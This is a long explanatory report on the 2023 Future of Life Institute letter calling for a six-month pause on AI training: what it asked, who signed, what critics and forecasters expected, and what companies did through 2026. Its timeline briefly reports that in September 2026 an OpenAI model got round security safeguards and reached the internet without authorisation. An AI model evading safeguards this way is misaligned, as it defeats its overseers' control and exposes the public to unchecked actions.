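# The 2023 call for a six-month AI pause: what supporters and critics expected, and what happened

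## What did the 2023 letter ask for?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including some of the best-known AI researchers, but the laboratories carried on training.

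Supporters and critics made many predictions about the letter, and enough has happened in the more than three years since to check a fair number of them. How well a prediction did depends partly on what FLI requested, which had more conditions than the phrase "six-month pause" suggests.

### GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore hold a conversation, write code or summarise a long document. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and rival companies had rushed to match it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. TIME called GPT-4 the most powerful AI system yet released and reported that researchers had brought forward their estimates of when artificial general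 intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses human cognitive ability, would arrive.

FLI dated its letter 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, but published it on 29 March, so some accounts put the letter one week after the release and others, including TIME's, put it two weeks after. FLI acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the embargoed text on social media early and that others had added false names to the list of signatories.

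Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were among those who founded FLI in 2014. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, was a major donor. FLI had published open letters before. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists one from 2015 on research priorities for AI and one against autonomous weapons that drew 34,378 signatures, more than the pause letter. It also lists the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a code of conduct with 5,720 signatories. Akhil (2023) wrote in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that many of these signatories had since gone to work at the largest AI laboratories. FLI opened the pause letter by quoting the principles and arguing that the industry had agreed to plan for advanced AI with proper care but was not doing so.

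FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits concerned with AI. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI invited them to sign.

### The case for stopping

FLI argued that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" while laboratories raced to build models that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to build nonhuman minds that might replace people, and to risk losing control of civilisation. FLI did not want unelected technology executives to decide these questions. It wanted developers to build powerful systems only when they had good reason to be confident in the outcome, with stronger reasons required for systems with larger possible effects.

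The letter then quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute, the amount of calculation used in training. FLI answered, "We agree. That point is now." By FLI's account, then, it disagreed with the leading laboratory mainly about timing, which may help explain why it addressed the companies first and governments only as a fallback.

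### The request, clause by clause

FLI addressed the letter to "all AI labs" and named no company or country. In an FAQ that it published on 31 March and kept updating, it narrowed this to "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train such a system. University groups and start-ups with modest hardware would not have had to stop any of their work.

FLI asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" but gave no date for resuming and no test that a laboratory would have to pass first. In its FAQ, it conceded that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Akhil went further in FLI's newsletter that same day, writing that new regulators, audits and liability rules should be in place before laboratories trained even larger models. Setting up a regulator alone would take more than six months. One signatory could therefore read the letter as asking for a short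 pause and another as asking for a stop of several years, and some objections to the letter apply to only one of these readings.

The threshold was the least precise part of the letter. FLI wrote "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter and "larger than GPT-4" in the FAQ, but a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its makers train it better. When pressed, FLI suggested using compute as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to training runs (the computation that produces a model) above a certain size, but it gave no number. It could hardly have given an exact one, because OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4, as Akhil remarked, and nobody outside the company could say for certain where the threshold was. A compute limit would also have left companies free to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

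FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", so outsiders would have needed a way to check that nobody was training in secret. FLI did not describe one. The closest it came was a call to track "large pools of computational capability", which would let an inspector notice a large training run. But developers and policymakers were to set up that tracking during the pause, so the first months of any pause would have rested largely on trust.

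The pause also had to "include all key actors", so a halt by one company would not meet the letter's terms. In its FAQ, FLI said it believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The evidence it offered that they would like a pause was thin. Company leaders had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, which does not show that they wanted to stop.

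Finally, FLI asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if companies could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not define "quickly" or specify which governments should act or what legal power they would use.

### What the pause was for, and what it left alone

FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase FLI borrowed from criminal law. This standard is much stricter than the one in the precedent FLI cited in a footnote, a set of principles from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), which call only for avoiding "unreasonable safety risk".

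Alongside this, developers were to work with policymakers on seven things:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute
- provenance and watermarking tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
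- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Most items on this list would make sense without a pause. FLI followed up on 12 April with *Policymaking in the Pause*, a paper of policy recommendations.

FLI said in its FAQ that it was not calling for a pause or ban on all AI research and development, or on the use of systems already on the market. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed online, and laboratories could have kept training models up to GPT-4's level and improving the ones they had. FLI asked for research to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and loyal. It promised a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had.

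FLI also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) because they feared the hazards. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest. FLI credited the conference with the progress in biotechnology that followed. Its other examples of society holding back were human cloning and modification of the human germline. These cases may not apply well to an industry of competing companies, and FLI did not argue at length that they do.

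### Who signed, and how many

Bengio is a Turing Award winner and the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila. Mila announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Russell is the co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Signatories from business included Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and been its biggest initial donor; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. FLI said that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

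Published counts of the letter's signatories vary considerably. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 in Fortune on the day the letter came out, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, counted more than 1,200 a day later. On 31 March Reuters gave more than 1,800, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter of the same date. The most likely explanation is a backlog. FLI describes using email verification, spam filters and staff review before publishing each signature, so published names would have lagged far behind submitted ones. A figure of 50,000 also circulates, but FLI's own counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026, and its index of letters gives the same number. If the newsletter was right, nearly all of the signatories signed within days.

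### Pause, moratorium, pacing, prohibition

People have used several words for slowing AI down, often loosely. Kahn's first-day report, for example, called FLI's whole request a moratorium. A pause is a temporary stop to training AI systems above a stated level, whether companies choose it or somebody orders it. A moratorium, as FLI used the word, is a pause that a government imposes.

Pacing means slowing the development of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) without stopping it. Company leaders and many of their staff have preferred this word in 2026. When employees of rival AI companies jointly asked Washington that July to support tools for pacing, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors,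 will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. This slows the progress from one model to the next while training continues.

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months and set no condition for ending it. In 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no end date, and governments would lift it only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

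### Three families of prediction

Many people expected the letter to fail because they thought competing companies would not stop in response to a petition and governments would not make them.

Others expected the call to backfire, for two reasons that are often confused. One was that a pause might let less careful developers catch up, or let computing power accumulate unused so that progress jumped when training resumed, a problem known as hardware overhang. The other was that the letter itself might do harm even without a pause, for instance by feeding the hype around the products it warned about. FLI was already answering the concerns about rivals and hype in its FAQ.

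The third expectation was that the letter would shift the debate even if no laboratory paused. FLI held this view too, writing that the letter and the proposed pause could help "channel the political will" for regulation.

These predictions cannot all be checked in the same way. "No leading laboratory will stop training for six months before the end of 2023" could be marked right or wrong once the year ended. A conditional forecast says what would follow if something else happened first. FLI made one when it wrote that a six-month pause was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and critics who thought that rivals would catch up made the opposite one. Neither forecast can be tested directly, because the pause never took place. Nearly every claim about the effects of a pause is conditional in this way. A critic who said in 2023 that the pause would not happen, and would do harm if it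 did, has therefore been proved right only about the first part. The second part needs indirect evidence, such as halts in other technologies, the partial training stops of 2026, or a check of the claim's assumptions.

### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: FLI dates its letter; it goes public on 29 March.
- May 2023: The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founds the campaign group PauseAI.
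- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 22 September 2023: The six months run out, and signatories call for regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that directs developers to share safety test results with the US government.
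- 1 November 2023: At a summit in Britain, 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- 13 March 2024: The European Parliament passes the EU AI Act.
- 22 March 2024: Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, writes that the companies "have not paused" and have if anything sped up.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- 22 September 2025: FLI dates its call to prohibit superintelligence, which it makes public in October.
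- July 2026: Employees of rival AI companies ask Washington to support tools for pacing.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace; major developers back him, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.
- September 2026: OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after one of them gets round security safeguards and reaches the internet without authorisation.
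- 30 November 2026: Amodei says that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.
- 3 December 2026: Anthropic's delay is still running, and Amodei has warned that he will extend it if security work falls short by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

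## Who expected the letter to bring about a pause?

Almost nobody who recorded their expectations in 2023 thought the laboratories would stop. Opponents called a pause unworkable. Many supporters privately agreed and had signed for other reasons, so the failure to get a pause did not prove these supporters wrong.

### Why people signed

The best evidence about the signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since emails to them were sure to arrive. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about one in four. They spoke to 21 people, mostly in late April and early May 2023.

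They asked each signatory for half an hour to discuss the letter, how far the person agreed with it, the state of AI and where it ought to go. Anyone without the time could fill in one of two online forms. The longer form had 20 items, including open questions, such as why the person had signed and what outcome they had wanted, and statements to rate from 1 to 5. One statement was that an AI moratorium was necessary, and another was that it would happen. It made sense to ask about these separately, because someone could sign the letter without believing either.

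According to Struckman and Kupiec, "almost none" of the contributors signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and more than a few thought it unrealistic or even the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told them that he neither expected nor hoped for a pause and doubted that any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own.

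Some contributors wanted the pause itself. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, thought slowing down would give people more time to prepare. But nobody Struckman and Kupiec spoke to was strongly confident that a pause would happen.

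Will Knight, in a Wired report on the study quoted by MIT News, wrote that relatively few signatories were worried about "a looming threat to humanity". They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some of these problems came from models already on sale, which FLI's proposed pause did not cover. A signatory who worried mostly about phishing emails written by GPT-4 would have gained little directly from a pause in training its successor.

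What they hoped for instead was to reach three audiences:

- **Developers.** Several signatories sympathised with the companies' engineers and blamed competition for the pace. Reiner thought that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and he suspected that they had already slowed a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely, partly because no company could trust the others to stop too. Perilli did not believe that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in their way.
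- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. John Edwards of Aston University had little faith in them, since in his view governments hardly understand technology except as a source of tax. Phillip Isola of MIT was more hopeful about the Biden administration, although he expected it to "mess it up".
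- **The public.** Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in new situations, said that he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed". James Koppel, who feared extinction and opposed building anything beyond GPT-4 at all, would have done a lot to persuade a single person to take the danger more seriously.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a course, without peer review, and describe their own sample as exceptionally small and biased. They give no count for "almost none". Three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and those who did may have been the ones with reservations to explain. The interviews also took place weeks after the letter came out, when it was clear that no laboratory had agreed to stop, and people tend to remember having expected what then happened. The tens of thousands who signed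 later through FLI's website may have been more hopeful than the invited experts. Still, signatories as far apart as Vardi, who wanted to deal with present dangers, and Koppel, who feared extinction, both saw the letter's value in the public statement.

### Supporters who looked beyond the six months

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, gave a similar account of his own aims in an interview with the news site Semafor as the six months ran out (Albergotti 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark said. He said his main goal had been to let people discuss slowing down without fear of being branded Luddites and scaremongers.

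Tegmark gave this answer in September 2023, when any other would have meant admitting failure. It is only partly consistent with what FLI published in March, which called for an immediate pause but conceded that coordination would take longer. Most plausibly, FLI would have welcomed a quick pause but planned for not getting one.

Tegmark did expect a different kind of pause. He wanted safety standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug makers to show that a product is safe before selling it. An AI company that could not yet show that its system was safe would have to wait, so the standards would themselves "cause there to be a pause". His forecast depended on politicians listening to voters, who he believed were on his side, over lobbyists. The forecast is more modest than the letter suggests, since such standards would stop only the companies that failed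 to meet them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the letter for its effect on later negotiations. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, written within days of its release, he said the pause was unlikely to happen and that its importance was "almost entirely" symbolic. He reasoned that six months would barely slow the industry. OpenAI would postpone GPT-5, if it had started training it, and Google and Anthropic might postpone similar systems. All of them could still collect data, refine their techniques, sell products and use the idle computing power on their existing models. He thought that anyone who called the pause a catastrophe for progress had misunderstood either the proposal or the industry, though he allowed that the misunderstanding might be his own.

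Mowshowitz thought the benefit would come from practice in coordinating. Companies often fail to cooperate because none of them believes the others will, so keeping one small agreement would make them more likely to trust a larger one. He therefore thought an early start was an advantage, even if nothing the laboratories were about to train was dangerous. He also thought training was the right step to restrict because it takes a great deal of money, time, data, expertise and specialised equipment, while rogue groups can do almost everything else to an existing model with few resources.

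This view explains why Mowshowitz defended the six-month length, which looked arbitrary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked why FLI chose six months and not six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz answered that six weeks would accomplish nothing and that nobody could get companies to agree to six years, while six months was long enough to matter and short enough to be acceptable. But the benefit he described depends on companies actually pausing. If they ignore the petition, they get no practice in cooperating, and the episode might confirm the belief that cooperation is hopeless. Mowshowitz's partial answer was that he was glad to see people state openly what they wanted.

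Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He explained why in a TIME article that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing. But he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take at least half as long as the more than 60 years between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023. That would be 30 years or more, and six months would cover less than 2% of it.

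Yudkowsky called instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), track every GPU sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved, which FLI had not asked for. He also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not predict that any of this would happen, and wrote that he and his partner would regard it as a miracle.

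Robin Hanson, an economist who saw little risk in the technology and opposed the letter, agreed with Yudkowsky that six months was the wrong length. By Mowshowitz's account, Hanson remarked that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. The two men drew opposite conclusions from this. Other supporters signed despite Yudkowsky's objection. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed more with the TIME article but signed the letter as a step in the right direction.

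### The argument that nobody would stop, or could

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was among the first prominent people to dismiss the idea. He told Reuters the week after the letter came out that he did not "really understand who they're saying could stop", and he wondered whether every country would agree and why they should, as Rigby reported in *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*. He thought that asking one group to pause would solve nothing, and that people should work out where the real difficulties lay and how best to use the technology. Gates was not neutral, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but his questions were reasonable.

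Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations able to train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, so it was fairly clear who would have to stop. It was less clear whether every country would agree. Tegmark told Albergotti in an interview that lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China. He argued that the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had, and that it would not want a Chinese company to build something able to overthrow it. Each government, he thought, could therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest and negotiate with the others afterwards. He added that outsiders could detect the largest computing centres from space by their power use, and that few companies make the chips inside them.

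Tegmark's argument makes a pause look more feasible than Gates thought, but it depends on governments believing that the danger is real. A government that expected only a better chatbot would have no reason of its own to stop anyone from building it.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the letter in an online conversation in April 2023. Ng summarised the conversation in his newsletter, *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage, Detecting Generated Text, Italy Bans ChatGPT* (2023). He called a pause "unworkable" unless governments intervened, and he thought intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. He also doubted that six months would make much difference, since he expected AGI to take decades. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, they also rejected the fear behind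 the letter, because they thought it very improbable that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would not be clever enough to give them good objectives.

Ng said that companies would not stop voluntarily, and they did not. He conceded that a government could make them stop, but he opposed a moratorium because he expected it to have bad consequences. Mowshowitz thought it strange to reject any call for coordination on the grounds that nobody ever coordinates, since people who reason this way help to make it true.

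The economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University became, in Mowshowitz's words, the "de facto opposition leader". He argued against the letter on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and on Twitter. According to Mowshowitz, who disagreed with him, Cowen argued that regulation seldom works as intended and that the American government could not be trusted with this one. He also argued that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent, so a six-month pause might never end. Mowshowitz's summary also included Cowen's criticisms that FLI had not explained how the politics would work or how long the later steps would take, and had not brought in clergy, politicians and other figures from outside technology, as a serious political campaign would have done.

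Mowshowitz replied that Cowen was judging the letter as if it were a bill before Congress, when FLI was asking a handful of companies to agree among themselves. This is a fair answer about FLI's first request, but a weaker one about its fallback, a government moratorium. A moratorium needs a political coalition, and most of the letter's signatories came from technology and academia. Since the companies were unlikely to agree, Cowen had criticized the part of the request that mattered more.

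Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the letter without saying that a pause was impossible. Speaking by video at an MIT event on 13 April 2023, he agreed that moving cautiously and with more rigour on safety was important, but said that the letter was not "the optimal way to address it", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He complained that it lacked most of the "technical nuance about where we need the pause". This complaint has some merit, given the vague threshold described earlier.

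Altman also said at the event that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He said the company was "nowhere close" to GPT-5, and on 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that it had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Together, these statements cover mid-April to mid-November 2023, longer than the six-month minimum FLI called for. If Altman was accurate, such a pause would have had little effect on OpenAI at the time.

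Altman's plan was not a pause in FLI's sense, because OpenAI could change it whenever it liked, outsiders could not check it, and other companies were not part of it. The Decoder concluded that Google, which was developing Gemini, would have its most powerful system yet later that year. Altman did not present the plan as a response to the letter, but his statements weaken one explanation for the refusal to sign, that a six-month pause would have been ruinously expensive. OpenAI may have objected more to the conditions attached, such as outside oversight and a possible government moratorium, or to the precedent, but Altman's public remarks do not show which.

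### What the forecasting sites recorded

Most of these people expressed their expectations in words, and it is hard to tell whether "little chance" meant 1% or 15%. Forecasting sites publish numbers. On Metaculus, users estimate the probability of an event, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. After the deadline, Metaculus "resolves" the question by recording the outcome under rules fixed in advance.

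One Metaculus question, *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in...*, was directly about the letter. About 40 forecasters judged whether Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would have signed it by then. Metaculus resolved the question as "No" for all five on 31 May 2023. This was the closest thing to a test of FLI's belief that the laboratories would like a pause, although a chief executive might privately welcome one and still not sign a petition that criticised his own company.

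Later questions were about pauses in general. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models...*, Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of their models before 1 January 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The question opened on 30 September 2023, a week after FLI's six months ran out, and drew 52 forecasters. Metaculus resolved it on 13 January 2025, again with a "No" for every company. The event was narrower than the pause FLI had wanted, because a company would have had to find dangerous capabilities in a particular model and stop work on it, whereas FLI asked companies to stop before they found anything.

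The forecasting question closest to a real pause was Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing...* (2024), which opened on 1 March 2024 and closed on 1 January 2026. It would have resolved yes if any one of the three companies had announced, for safety reasons, a pause of any length on all training runs above a certain size. That was a lower bar than FLI's. The community forecast was 4% when the question had 81 forecasters and 2.5% (range 1% to 5%) when it had 85. By October 2025 it had fallen to 0.1%. None of the three companies made such an announcement before the deadline. OpenAI's training delay came in September 2026, nearly nine months after the question closed.

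Forecasters also doubted that there would be joint action, the kind of cooperation Mowshowitz had hoped to start. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement...* (2023), which opened on 17 May, concerned a commitment to constrain the capabilities of their AI before 2026. The forecast was once 10%, four times the figure for a training pause shown on the same page, but had fallen to 0.5% among 59 forecasters by the last months of 2025. This drop so close to the deadline suggests that forecasters had seen no qualifying statement.

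They were less sure about individual commitments. In October 2025, 47 Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company, would publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI systems before 2027. The question was still open in early December 2026. Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed limits on AI's intelligence on 30 November, but it is not clear that these count as a commitment about autonomy.

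### How much credit a correct "No" deserves

The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave a training pause 4% and then saw no pause scores

(0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016.

Somebody who had no idea and said 50% would score 0.25, about 156 times the 0.0016 scored by the 4% forecaster. If a company had paused, the 4% forecaster would have scored 0.96², or about 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

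The 0.0016 score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because anyone who assumes that unusual things do not happen would get it too. Suppose the true chance of a pause was 10%. If no pause comes, a forecaster who correctly says 10% scores 0.01, while one who wrongly says 4% scores 0.0016 and looks better. This will happen nine times out of ten. In the remaining case, the accurate forecaster does better, scoring 0.81 against 0.92. Over many similar questions, the accurate forecaster has the lower average, 0.0900 against 0.0936, but that difference is too small to detect from one question.

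So the outcomes are evidence against anyone who was confident that a company would stop, but hardly anyone was. They cannot show whether the chance was 1%, 4% or 10%. A community forecast of 0.1% a few months before a deadline is even weaker evidence of foresight, because most of the time in which a pause could have happened had already passed.

### Forecasts about governments

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one question concerned FLI's fallback of government intervention. It was titled *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training...* and had a deadline of 1 January 2025. Its creator quoted the letter as the reason for asking. To count, the commitment had to be an executive order, a law or a binding decision by a federal agency. It had to define a "sufficiently large" run by a specific threshold, such as a number of parameters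 (the adjustable values inside a model) or an amount of computation. It needed a start date but no end date, and it had to restrict such runs, for example by requiring a permit or penalising companies that ignored safety rules. The government did not have to enforce anything by the deadline.

One commenter put the chance of a restriction at 15% to 20%, far higher than the figures Metaculus users later gave for a voluntary pause. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because a permit system could have let training continue. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the nearest the United States came, but it did not require developers to get permission to train, so on a plain reading of the conditions it fell short. A generous judge might have disagreed, because the conditions included permits and penalties only as examples of a restriction.

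FLI also helped to produce forecasts. In 2023 its policy team and Metaculus ran a two-day workshop called AI Pathways, where about 20 experts and professional forecasters considered which policies would most reduce the risk from AI. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI had advanced and how far laboratories and countries cooperated. Participants worked out which developments would lead towards each world and then estimated the probability of those developments.

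On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", so new information could easily shift them. For one question, participants estimated the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without US controls on computing hardware. An organisation counted as being at the forefront if it had done a training run within a factor of ten of the one that first produced transformative AI. The two estimates were 51% and 68%, and the lower one was presumably for a world with the controls. Only one of them can be scored, because the United States will either have adopted such controls by 2030 or not.

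One of the four worlds, "Pause Perdures", contained a lasting pause, and the group that worked on it wrote a story of how that might happen. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 a terrorist cell uses a GPT-5-level model to hack the email accounts and security cameras of politicians in several countries, then blackmails them with a mixture of real and fabricated material. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. When Interpol uncovers the plot, public alarm pushes governments to act, and the United States leads the way to a treaty banning training runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). China resists at first, then joins because access to AI chips depends on it. The chips are built so that governments can track them and shut them down remotely.

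The story was an illustration with no stated probability, but it indicates what FLI's collaborators thought a lasting pause would require. In it, governments act only after a disaster, and few organisations are able to cheat. Isola had told Struckman and Kupiec that many people in his field also thought it would take a first catastrophe to get regulation. The group's date for GPT-5 was close to OpenAI's actual release in August 2025. Their assumption about China was badly wrong. In the story, no Chinese developer has matched even GPT-4 when the pause begins, whereas DeepSeek and others had done so by early 2025.

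## Did any company or government pause?

No company stopped training frontier models for six months between March 2023 and early December 2026, and no government ordered one to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, including some training of the kind FLI wanted paused. Those halts were shorter and narrower than the one FLI called for, and each company set its own terms.

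### The six months after the letter

The minimum pause FLI requested would have run from the end of March to late September 2023. If Altman's statements that April and May were accurate, OpenAI did not train a successor to GPT-4 during those six months. In May 2024, it announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. OpenAI therefore came closer than any other leading laboratory to doing what FLI asked, though it chose the timing itself.

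Google kept training throughout the proposed pause. On 10 May 2023 it told developers at its annual conference that its next model, Gemini, was still in training, and it released the first versions in December. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that training the largest version, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. So during the proposed pause Google was probably carrying out a training run that used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4's.

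Anthropic released Claude 2 in July and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. Neither seems to have been trained with more compute than GPT-4, so the pause FLI proposed would have allowed both.

Musk's case is more awkward because he signed the letter while he was starting a competing AI company. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost three weeks before FLI published the letter. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Musk was not breaking the letter's terms by starting the company, since X.AI had no model when the letter came out and the pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

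### Training at GPT-4's scale

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it estimated had taken over 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-4 was the first, and in 2024 developers announced roughly two a month.

These counts are estimates because most developers keep their compute secret. A model can also use more than 10²⁵ FLOP and still be worse than GPT-4. But FLI had suggested compute as a proxy, and by that measure companies passed the threshold dozens of times in just over two years.

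### Was GPT-4's long lead a pause in effect?

One could argue that the industry paused without meaning to. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and no rival released a model that clearly matched it until Google and Anthropic did in February and March 2024. For about a year, the public saw nothing much more powerful than GPT-4, roughly as they would have if every laboratory had followed FLI's call.

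Some of the best evidence for this view came out only in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of pretraining. He used a measure called perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its log-perplexity is the average, over a long test text, of

−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that predicts better scores lower. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). With natural logarithms, which are the usual convention, e^0.91 is about 2.5. GPT-4 was therefore as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.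 For GPT-3.5 the figure is 2.7.

Mowshowitz, who had supported the 2023 letter, examined the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. By the chart's measure, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for far longer than six months.

That still does not amount to a pause. FLI asked companies to stop training, and Google, for one, was training a larger model than GPT-4 during the lull in releases. GPT-5.2 was also far more capable than GPT-4 despite its similar score. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. FLI's wording, "more powerful than GPT-4", covers models that improved through later-stage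 training or longer reasoning.

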